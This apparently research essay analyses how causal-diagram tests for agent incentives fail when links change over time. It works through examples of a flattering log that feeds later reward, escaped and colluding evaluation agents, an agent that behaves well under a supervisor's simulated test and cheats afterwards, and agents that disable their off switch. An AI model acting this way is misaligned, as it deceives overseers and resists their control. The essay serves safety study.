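If a company begins retraining its click model on its own users partway through the year, it adds an arrow to the recommender's diagram. The graphical tests take the arrows as given. Everitt and colleagues concede that their diagrams handle such changes poorly but give no example. A conclusion that rests on a missing path still holds when links change in strength, but it can fail when links are added or removed, even if the analyst has drawn a correct diagram for every month.

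### A log that feeds the reward a month later

Suppose an agent runs for two months and maximises its total reward. In month 1 it can write to a log, but nothing reads it. In month 2 engineers take away the agent's write access as a precaution, then connect the log to the program that computes the reward.

An analyst checks each month in turn. In month 1 an arrow runs from the decision to the log, but none leaves the log. In month 2 an arrow runs from the log to the reward, but none runs from the decision to the log. Neither diagram has a path from decision through log to reward, so the test finds no instrumental control incentive in either month. But whatever the agent wrote in month 1 is still in the log in month 2, and the time-unrolled diagram contains the path

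month 1 decision → month 1 log → month 2 log → month 2 reward.

Suppose the agent's ordinary work earns a reward of 10 a month. Writing a flattering entry in the log lowers its reward by 1 in month 1 but raises it by 5 in month 2. Over the two months, an agent that leaves the log alone earns 20, and one that writes the entry earns 9 + 15 = 24. The agent therefore does best by writing to the log in month 1, when the log doesn't yet affect anything. If the agent is unsure whether the engineers will connect the log, writing the entry still raises its expected total reward whenever the chance that they will exceeds 20 per cent. An agent that maximised only the current month's reward would not write the entry.

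Both monthly diagrams are correct, but it is a mistake to combine the conclusions drawn from them, because neither diagram includes the arrow from one month's log to the next month's. If the links had stayed the same, checking any single month would have caught the problem, since the other two arrows would have appeared in the same diagram.

Overlaying the monthly diagrams, without a separate copy of each variable for each month, catches this case but goes wrong in others.

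| What happens | Each month alone | Monthly diagrams overlaid | Time-unrolled diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can write in month 1; log feeds reward in month 2 | No path | Path | Path |
| Log feeds reward in month 1; agent can write in month 2 | No path | Path | No path |
| Agent can write in month 1; engineers wipe the log; log feeds reward in month 2 | No path | Path | No path |
| Agent can write in month 1; a script then copies the log to a database, which feeds reward in month 2 | No path | No path | Path |

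The overlay ignores the order of events, so it raises a false alarm when the log stops affecting the reward before the agent gains access. It also misses the database because the copying happens between the months.

The analyst needs a diagram of the whole period over which the agent collects reward, because even checking two months at a time can miss a causal path. Suppose the agent can edit a script in month 1, the script can write to the log in month 2, and the log feeds the reward in month 3. A diagram of months 1 and 2 lacks the link from the log to the reward, and a diagram of months 2 and 3 lacks the link from the agent to the script.

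### Drawing every link that could exist

The safe course is to draw one time-unrolled diagram with every arrow that could exist at any time in the period, including arrows between time steps. Everitt and colleagues do not state the following result, but it follows from their proof for instrumental control incentives:

If the diagram of all possible links has no directed path from the agent's decision through X to a utility node, the agent never has an instrumental control incentive on X, whichever links turn out to exist.

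Their theorem covers a single decision, but they note that this decision can be the choice of a whole policy. The diagram then has a policy node with an arrow to every action. Information links into the actions count as ordinary arrows, because what the agent observes affects what it does. Any path from an action is part of a longer path from the policy node, so checking the paths from that node covers every time step.

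The proof adds only one step to the original. However the links turn out, each variable can be given the function it would really have, which ignores any parent whose link is absent. Since a function may ignore some of its inputs, these functions are a parameterization of the diagram containing all possible links. The original proof then applies unchanged. If that diagram has no path from the decision to utility through X, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility, so there is no incentive under any policy.

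The dates of the changes can be random, and if the agent cannot affect them, they can be part of the noise, which need not be independent for this test. If the agent can affect whether a link exists, the diagram needs a node for whether the link exists. For example, the agent might persuade an administrator to restore its write access in month 2. The diagram then has a path from the agent's decision through the administrator and the log to the reward, and it admits an incentive to influence the administrator as well as the log.

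The diagram must also have no loops. Separate copies of each variable for each month usually prevent loops. But if X might affect Y within a month in one possible future, and Y might affect X in another, the analyst has to divide the month into shorter steps.

For the other incentive concepts, adding extra arrows can hide an incentive. In the grade-prediction example, race has no value of information while the predictor observes the applicant's high school. If the predictor loses access to the high school halfway through the year, race would improve its predictions from then on. But a diagram of all possible links still includes the link from high school, so the test finds no value of information for race. As the proof above explains, a function in the environment may ignore an input, but value of information compares the best policies, which use every helpful observation the diagram allows.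 Including every possible link does work for response incentives and value of control if the analyst looks for paths in the full diagram without first discarding observations that seem unnecessary.

### The price of the extra arrows

Adding arrows can create paths but never removes any, so the more links are possible, the fewer incentives the test rules out. Suppose a company has 20 data stores. In a typical month the agent can write to 4 of them and the reward program reads 3. If the two sets are chosen independently, they share 0.6 stores on average. Over a year of changing permissions, the agent might be able to write to 12 stores at some point and the program might read 9, which raises the average overlap to 5.4. The order of events rules out some of these, such as a store that the program stopped reading before the agent could write to it. If every link is possible in every month, the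 test rules out almost nothing.

The diagram of all possible links can also contain a path that would never exist in practice. Suppose the engineers will follow one of two plans: let the agent write to the log but never connect the log to the reward, or connect the log to the reward but never let the agent write to it. Neither plan creates a path from the agent through the log to the reward, but a diagram with the links from both plans has one.

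The analyst could avoid this false alarm by drawing a separate time-unrolled diagram for each possible future. If the agent can't affect which future occurs, and no diagram has a path through the log, the proof applies to each diagram and the agent has no incentive to control the log. But if ten links can each be present or absent in each of 12 months, there are 2¹²⁰ (about 10³⁶) possible futures to draw, while the all-possible-links diagram needs at most 120 additional arrows.

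### How anyone knows that a link is missing

An analyst can leave an arrow out of a causal diagram because of how the system works, because a barrier blocks the influence, or because of an assumption about the world. The reward-tampering paper makes assumptions of all three kinds. The designers can make the reward function state-based by choosing its formula. It stays private only if nobody else inspects it. Whether it is uninformative about transitions depends on the world, so an event such as the flood in the earlier example can make that assumption false without anyone changing the system.

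The absence of a causal link is easiest to check when the design rules the link out. If an agent judges future states by today's reward function, engineers can see from the formula that later reward functions don't affect those judgments. This remains true until someone edits the formula, and a company can require a new analysis before each edit. But a running program can differ from its design. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through particular moves. A diagram based on the rules of the game would omit the arrow from the player's moves to the program itself.

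Barriers are less reliable because the agent may be able to act on them. A more cautious diagram includes the barrier as a node, with one arrow from the agent's decision to the barrier and another from the barrier to whatever it protects. A strong barrier makes influence along this path unlikely, but that doesn't justify leaving the path out of the diagram.

The claim in the reward-tampering paper that its design principles are "robust to arbitrary increases in agent capability" holds if the missing arrows stay missing as agents improve. An arrow that is missing because a formula omits an input will stay missing however capable the agent becomes, but one that is missing only because a barrier stops the agent may appear when a stronger agent gets past it.

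According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models undergoing cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned shared message board. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, counted about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes. A causal diagram of the intended set-up would have had no arrows between those agents or from them to Hugging Face.

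Tests can provide evidence that a link is missing, but the evidence can go out of date. In month 1, an engineer could write random entries to the log and confirm that the reward does not change. The result would be correct for month 1, but it would not show whether the link is still missing in month 2.

If 300 independent attempts to cross a barrier all fail, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below 1 per cent. This assumes that the success rate is the same for every attempt, including future ones. The graphical test does not need stationarity, but the evidence for a missing arrow may depend on it. The arrow is also still present if attempts succeed only rarely. If each of 1,000 agents independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will.

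### Joining models of different periods

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) describes how to build a long model out of shorter ones. Its structural causal decision models resemble the numerical models of Everitt and colleagues, but some of their variables can be open inputs, with no function or probability distribution of their own. Two models join at the variables they share, called the bridge. Each bridge variable must be an open input to one of the models.

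In the example, a person divides their income between spending now and saving for a second period. In the simplest version, the first period affects the second only through the money saved. In another version, people who spent a lot in the first period get less satisfaction from the same spending in the second, so the link between the periods has to include past spending as well as savings.

The log is the same kind of bridge variable. In month 2 it is an open input, because nothing in that month's model determines what the agent wrote earlier. An analyst who looks only at month 2 can at least see that the reward depends on something set outside the model.

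Benthall and Lujan mainly aim for reusable models and faster computation, but their definition of joining two models also suits links that change on known dates. The two models can have different arrows, and the joined model keeps the arrows of both. So the analyst can check one month at a time after all, provided each check takes account of the months before it. At the end of each month, the analyst lists the bridge variables that the agent could have affected, either directly or through variables already on the list. If a path leads from a listed variable to a later reward, the agent may have an incentive to control that variable. For example, the log goes on the list in month 1 and has a path to reward in month 2. If the engineers wipe the log between the months, it comes off the list.

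When the functions are known, joined models also give the size of the incentive. Let L be 1 if the flattering entry is in the log and 0 otherwise. The best the agent can do in month 2 is

v₂(L) = 10 + 5L,

and in month 1 it chooses L to maximise 10 − L + v₂(L). The effect through the log is v₂(1) − v₂(0) = 5.

One of Benthall and Lujan's conditions could mislead an analyst looking for incentives. They show that an analyst can solve the later period first if the agent's later decisions and observations d-separate the bridge from the later utilities. If the agent can read the log in month 2, the log is one of those observations and the condition holds, but the agent still gains 5 by writing the entry. The condition allows the analyst to solve the months separately, but does not show that the agent has no reason to influence the bridge between them.

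A structural causal decision process repeats one such model in every period, so its arrows are the same each time. To represent the log, the modeller would have to draw both decision → log and log → reward in every month, add a state variable for the month, and choose functions that ignore the log or the decision in months when the corresponding link is absent. This gives the same arrows as the all-possible-links diagram, so the graphical test rules out no more than before.

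Structural causal decision processes do help with one easily overlooked link, the agent's memory. Standard models of partial observation usually give the agent a memory of all relevant information from its past. In a structural causal decision process, the agent remembers something only if the modeller includes a variable that carries it forward. In one of Benthall and Lujan's examples, the agent also chooses how accurately to remember, with a penalty for greater accuracy. An analyst who assumes that an agent starts each run afresh must therefore leave a specific arrow out of the causal diagram, and can ask whether a file that survives between runs might restore it.

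### Links with conditions attached

Another option is to label each arrow with the conditions under which it operates. A path then matters only if the conditions on all its arrows can hold together in the same possible future. This can remove false alarms without requiring a separate diagram for each future.

The counterfactual oracle, the question-answering system that earns a reward only for answers nobody reads, shows how labels help. An unlabeled diagram of all the possible links has a path from answer through world to reward. Labels show that the two arrows on this path never operate together for the same answer, so the analyst can discard the path.

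The same reasoning would be wrong for the log. The arrow from decision to log operates only in month 1, and the arrow from log to reward only in month 2. The decision can still influence the reward, even though the two arrows never operate in the same month, because the log keeps its contents from one month to the next. The labels have to apply to the separate copies in a time-unrolled diagram.

Labels are also safe only if the agent cannot affect their conditions. The oracle meets this requirement because a random draw decides whether people read each answer. If an answer's wording could influence whether people read it, changing the answer might change which arrows operate, and the analyst could no longer discard the path.

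Even with a random draw, the oracle's guarantee can fail over a series of questions. Suppose people read Monday's answer and the markets react. On Tuesday nobody reads the answer, and the oracle earns a reward for correctly predicting those same markets. If it maximises its total reward for the week, a path runs from Monday's answer through the markets to Tuesday's reward, and the oracle could gain by making the markets easier to predict. The path disappears if the oracle maximises only the reward for the current question.

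## Whether incentive conclusions still need a learning guarantee

A missing path in a causal diagram shows that an agent cannot gain by influencing something, but the agent may not know this. Everitt and colleagues define incentives by what the best policies would do or gain in the true model of the environment. A trained agent acts on what it has learned, which may be wrong or out of date. Predicting its behaviour from a diagram therefore seems to require assuming that its estimates approach the truth or stay close to it, which is what convergence and tracking results try to justify. In a later essay, Everitt and colleagues list computational limits and the choice of learning algorithm alongside incentives as forces that shape behaviour.

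### Acting on a link that no longer exists

Suppose an agent can write a flattering entry in its log every day, but each entry lowers its reward by 1. For 1,000 days, a program reads the log and adds 5 to the reward for each entry, so the agent learns to write them. Engineers then permanently disconnect the log. No causal path now runs from the agent through the log to its reward, so the instrumental control incentive is gone, whatever policy the agent follows. But the agent keeps writing entries because it still estimates that each one adds 5 to its reward.

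If the agent averages all its past experience, it needs 4,000 more entries, or about 11 years, before that estimate falls to 1 and the entries no longer seem worth making. With a constant step size of 0.1, it needs only 16 more. The graphical conclusion is correct throughout this time, since the agent gains nothing from the log and loses 1 a day by keeping it.

To predict that the agent will stop, an analyst needs a guarantee that it will learn that one effect is now zero. This is a modest guarantee, because the agent doesn't have to find the best policy or understand the rest of its environment. Some designs don't need even that, because an agent that judges the future by today's reward function leaves later reward functions out of its calculation and so has nothing to learn about that link.

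Learning can also go wrong when nothing has changed. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, Q-learning sometimes gave up immediate reward although only immediate reward counted. Everitt and colleagues give another example, the actor-critic method, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them by predicting reward. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state, although it has no instrumental control incentive by the single-agent definition. If the state later stops affecting the reward, the actor will keep behaving this way until the critic's scores reflect the change.

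The agent in the log example eventually stops writing entries because each one carries a penalty. Without that penalty, it would never learn from experience to stop. And if a single mistaken attempt could do lasting damage, the agent might learn too late.

### A sealed room and a theorem about the limit

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a structural argument with an asymptotic one. Its theoretical agent, BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps receive zero reward. The agent chooses actions only to maximise reward in the current episode.

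The structural argument rests on a causal influence diagram. BoMAI's actions can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves the room, and by then the computer has recorded all the rewards for that episode. The diagram therefore has no path from an action through the outside world to those rewards, so the agent gains nothing by seeking power outside. This argument requires the room to stay sealed but needs no assumption about learning or stationarity.

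Cohen and colleagues themselves warn that an agent may behave badly even if its diagram has the right properties, because the agent must first learn how the world works. They prove that BoMAI's predictions become accurate for its own policy and for that of a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes when the agent expects to learn enough from watching. But accurate predictions about familiar behaviour don't guarantee accurate predictions about untried actions. For example, one model of the world might identify the reward with the number the operator enters, and another with the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the data. An agent that used the second model might trick the operator into arranging for someone to alter the memory later.

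The asymptotic argument addresses this problem. BoMAI assigns a prior probability to every model in a large class of programs, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and plans with the most probable model. Cohen and colleagues penalise models that need a lot of memory to predict events within an episode by including a factor βˡ in the prior, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model uses for this and β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, a model that needs ten extra cells to follow the outside world during an episode starts out ten billion times less probable than one that doesn't, other things being equal.

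"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" calls a model "benign" if the rewards it predicts in an episode don't depend on outside events caused by that episode's actions. The paper proves that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof assumes that the true environment has a positive prior probability, and that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one. The paper gives only indirect evidence for the second assumption: the better agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments.

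The programs can depend on the whole history, so the theorem allows the world outside to change in any way that some program in the class can describe. But it doesn't allow every change to the room. For example, if someone connected the computer to the internet, the agent's actions could affect outside events in time to change its reward. The true model would then no longer be benign, and an agent that learned it would have a reason to seek influence outside the room. Cohen and colleagues don't discuss this case, but the conclusion follows from their definitions.

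The theorem also gives no time by which the agent will have settled on benign models. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers only informal claims about what happens before then. The structural argument shows that a well-informed BoMAI would have no use for outside power, and the asymptotic argument shows that BoMAI will probably become well informed enough, but neither covers the period before it does.

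### A stop signal that changes its meaning

Claims that an incentive is present depend even more on learning. Suppose a warehouse robot sees a lamp before it decides whether to enter an aisle. The lamp is red when someone is working in the aisle, which is half the time, and blue when the aisle is empty. Entering an empty aisle earns 1, entering an occupied one earns −4, and stopping earns 0. The best policy is to stop on red and enter on blue, which earns 0.5 on average.

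The warehouse then buys new lamps from a supplier that uses the opposite code. The best policy is now to enter on red and stop on blue, which again earns 0.5. The diagram's arrows stay the same. Every optimal policy responds to the lamp both before and after the change, so the response incentive persists, but the robot keeps following the old code.

Suppose the agent keeps a separate estimate of the value of entering for each lamp colour. If it has entered 1,000 times on blue and averages all its experience, it will enter 251 occupied aisles before its estimate for blue turns negative. With a constant step size of 0.1, it will enter three. Once the estimate is negative, the agent stops on both colours, so it no longer responds to the lamp.

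The robot can discover that red is now safe only by entering on red despite its negative estimate of that action. If the estimate is −4 and the step size is 0.1, it needs to enter on red 16 times. If it does this at 5 per cent of red lamps, it will see about 320 red lamps before it learns this.

| Stage | On red | On blue | Average reward | Does the decision depend on the lamp? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
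| Old lamps | Stop | Enter | 0.5 | Yes |
| New lamps, old policy | Stop | Enter | −2 | Yes, in the wrong way |
| After bad experiences on blue | Stop | Stop | 0 | No |
| After experiments on red | Enter | Stop | 0.5 | Yes |

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that graphical analysis distinguishes only between responding and not responding, so it can't show whether an agent will respond appropriately. A further difficulty arises in the third stage, where the learned policy lacks a response that every optimal policy has.

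How long the robot takes to recover depends on how much it can infer from each mistake. If it treats the code as one hidden variable and the lamps never fail, a single collision on blue proves that the code is reversed and that red is now safe. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) develops this kind of planning for agents that don't know which shift has occurred. The agent maintains a joint belief about the current state and dynamics. This helps the robot only if it already considered a reversed code possible.

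Knowing which variable causes which doesn't always speed up recovery. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues, 2020) compares models of one cause and one effect, and finds that the causal model adapts much faster when a change affects the cause. In the warehouse, the person in the aisle is the cause and the lamp's colour is the effect. The change affects how the colour depends on the person, so that finding doesn't apply.

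### Different responses to the same interruption

Even agents that have finished learning can respond differently to the same environment, because their algorithms pursue different objectives. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this in an extended MDP where something may replace the action that the agent chose. It might be a supervisor, a safety constraint or damage to a robot's motors. They add a function

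P_A(a | π, s),

which gives the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. Since the function can depend on the whole policy, it can represent an overseer who tests how the agent behaves in one situation before letting it act in another.

An agent that wants to avoid such modifications has two options. It can steer towards states where they are less restrictive, for example by disabling its off switch, or it can adjust its policy so that it doesn't trigger them. Langlois and Everitt call the reasons for doing so an adversarial state incentive and an adversarial policy incentive. In an ordinary MDP, the usual learning objectives all lead to optimal policies. Once something can modify the actions, they diverge:

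- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that earn more. They take full account of modifications, so both incentives are possible.
- Q-learning ignores modifications of every kind, as it does interruptions. It therefore learns the best policy for an environment without them, and has neither incentive.
- Virtual Sarsa applies Orseau and Armstrong's repair of Sarsa to modifications in general, and reaches the same result as Q-learning.
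- Empirical Sarsa is Sarsa without that repair. It takes account of future modifications but not of a modification to the current action, so only the state incentive is possible.

Langlois and Everitt prove that the last three algorithms converge to these solutions if the environment is fixed and every action occurs infinitely often in every state. Empirical Sarsa also needs a solution to exist, and they construct an environment that has none.

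In the main experiment, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10 per cent of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. In simulation, completing the task honestly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

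| Algorithm | Choice | Action in simulation | Action attempted in reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, but supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit, but supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

The expected rewards follow from the payoffs, and an honest agent that chose reality would earn 1.8. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Evolution strategies earned the most by behaving well in the supervisor's test and cheating afterwards. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

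Ignoring modifications isn't always desirable, though. In two small gridworlds, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not disable the off switch, but they also drank whisky that made their later moves partly random. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer can get good behaviour in both gridworlds by treating the whisky's randomness as part of the environment, so that the algorithm records the move the agent chose instead of the one it made.

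The diagrams in this work describe what each algorithm optimises, which may differ from the environment that produces its data. An analyst who drew only the environment would find a path from disabling the switch to higher reward and might wrongly predict that Q-learning would disable the switch. So the analyst must also study the update rule.

Some of these conclusions also hold when supervision changes. Langlois and Everitt keep P_A fixed, but Q-learning's target doesn't depend on P_A. Supervisors can therefore keep changing their rules for interrupting the agent without moving that target, as long as the rest of the environment stays fixed and every action still occurs often enough. The same changes can move empirical Sarsa's target. If the rest of the environment drifts, even Q-learning needs a proof that it tracks its moving target.

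Tracking may also make an agent less consistent about whether it disables its off switch. In the off-switch experiment, some virtual Sarsa runs fluctuated between leaving the switch alone and disabling it. Langlois and Everitt attribute a late rise in disabling to instability from the fixed learning rate. A learner that has to keep adapting can't let its learning rate shrink to zero, so it may fluctuate in the same way.

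### Whether capable agents must have learned the right model

Defenders of incentive analysis can reply that a sufficiently capable agent must already know what affects what. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent performs well across a large enough set of changes to its environment, one can reconstruct a causal model of that environment from the agent's policies alone.

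To see how the reconstruction works, suppose an agent bets on whether an aisle is occupied and earns 1 for a correct bet. The aisle is occupied with an unknown probability p. An experimenter intervenes by clearing it with probability q, and tells the agent q. The aisle is then occupied with probability (1 − q)p, so an optimal agent switches to betting on "empty" once this falls below 0.5. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then (1 − 0.375)p = 0.5, so p = 0.8. Richens and Everitt find such switching points for many combinations of interventions and use them to recover both the probabilities and the arrows among all variables upstream of the utility.

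For optimal agents, the reconstruction is exact except in finely tuned environments. For agents with small regret, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and the reconstructed graph may lack weak links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after a shift. This would answer the objection for any agent that meets the theorem's conditions, but drift makes those conditions hard to meet.

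The agent must have low regret, without retraining, after every local shift and after random mixtures of local shifts. A local shift transforms one variable's values without reference to the others. In the basic version of the theorem, the agent is told which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem also covers agents that perform well without being told, since an agent could ignore this information.

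Unannounced shifts are therefore allowed, but often no agent can satisfy the regret condition for them. Before its first mistake, the warehouse robot cannot tell which code the lamps use. If it always stops, it loses all the available reward, so its regret is 0.5 under either code. Any other policy has higher regret under at least one code. The theorem requires low regret immediately, so it doesn't apply while the robot is still learning the code.

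The theorem also assumes that decisions don't affect utility through the environment. This excludes the recommender, most MDPs, and every case where an agent could have an instrumental control incentive on its environment, because such an incentive requires an environmental variable between the decision and the utility. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this restriction. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version for agents whose actions affect their environment, in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

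Low regret doesn't rule out pointless influence either. In the log example, each useless entry lowers the agent's reward by 1, so an agent with an average regret of at most 0.1 can write one on at most a tenth of days. But if entries don't lower the reward, the agent can write one every day without any regret. Similarly, a recommender could manipulate its users for no benefit and still have an optimal policy, provided the manipulation didn't reduce its clicks.

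A sequel considers agents that face new goals instead of new environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, show how to recover the transition probabilities from an agent that can pursue many goals with several steps. If n is the largest number of steps in a goal and the agent's success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error for a transition with probability P is at most

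√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.024 for goals of 1,001 steps. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the method also worked for agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

This theorem explicitly assumes a stationary environment. The method gives the agent a choice between two goals, such as making a transition succeed at most k times in n attempts or more than k times. It estimates the transition's probability from the value of k at which the agent changes its choice. If the true probability were 0.2 for the first half of the attempts and 0.8 for the second half, a well-informed agent would change its choice near k = n/2. The method would then return about 0.5, which is wrong for both halves. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability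 and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random or can't see the whole state, but still assumes stationarity.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent optimal only for immediate outcomes need not have learned any transition probabilities. Designers who make agents short-sighted to remove long-term incentives therefore can't use the theorem to argue that such an agent understands its environment. Even an agent that has learned the transition probabilities may not know which variables affect which, because when two variables change in the same time step, the same probabilities usually fit either direction of influence. The agent can handle new goals without this causal knowledge, but would need it to handle some changes in the environment.

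The reply therefore replaces one learning guarantee with another. Instead of proving that a particular algorithm converges, an analyst has to establish that the agent performs well across many shifts. This helps in practice, because a company can test its agent's performance even if nobody can analyse its training. But the tests cover only the shifts that someone thought to include, and they measure reward, which a recommender might earn through manipulation.

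### Evidence from language-model agents

Researchers can also test directly whether incentives predict what trained agents do. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) reports 240 runs with two language models on 60 personal-assistant tasks. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy that changed the resources available to the model raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 per cent (p = 0.008), at 4.8 times the cost.

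The first result suggests that telling a model about a reward doesn't necessarily give it an incentive. The second is harder to interpret because a model with more resources may simply be more capable. Su describes graphical analysis as a separate line of work and doesn't test its predictions.

The MONA experiments came closer to such a test. The diagram ruled out an incentive for multi-step tricks, and the language model trained with MONA didn't learn the trick that ordinary reinforcement learning taught. In the gridworld study *Satisfied, Not Solving*, by contrast, the trained agents tampered far more than the optimal policy did. Neither study changed the environment during training. To test the objection, a study would have to remove an incentive partway through training and measure how long the agent kept acting as if the incentive remained.
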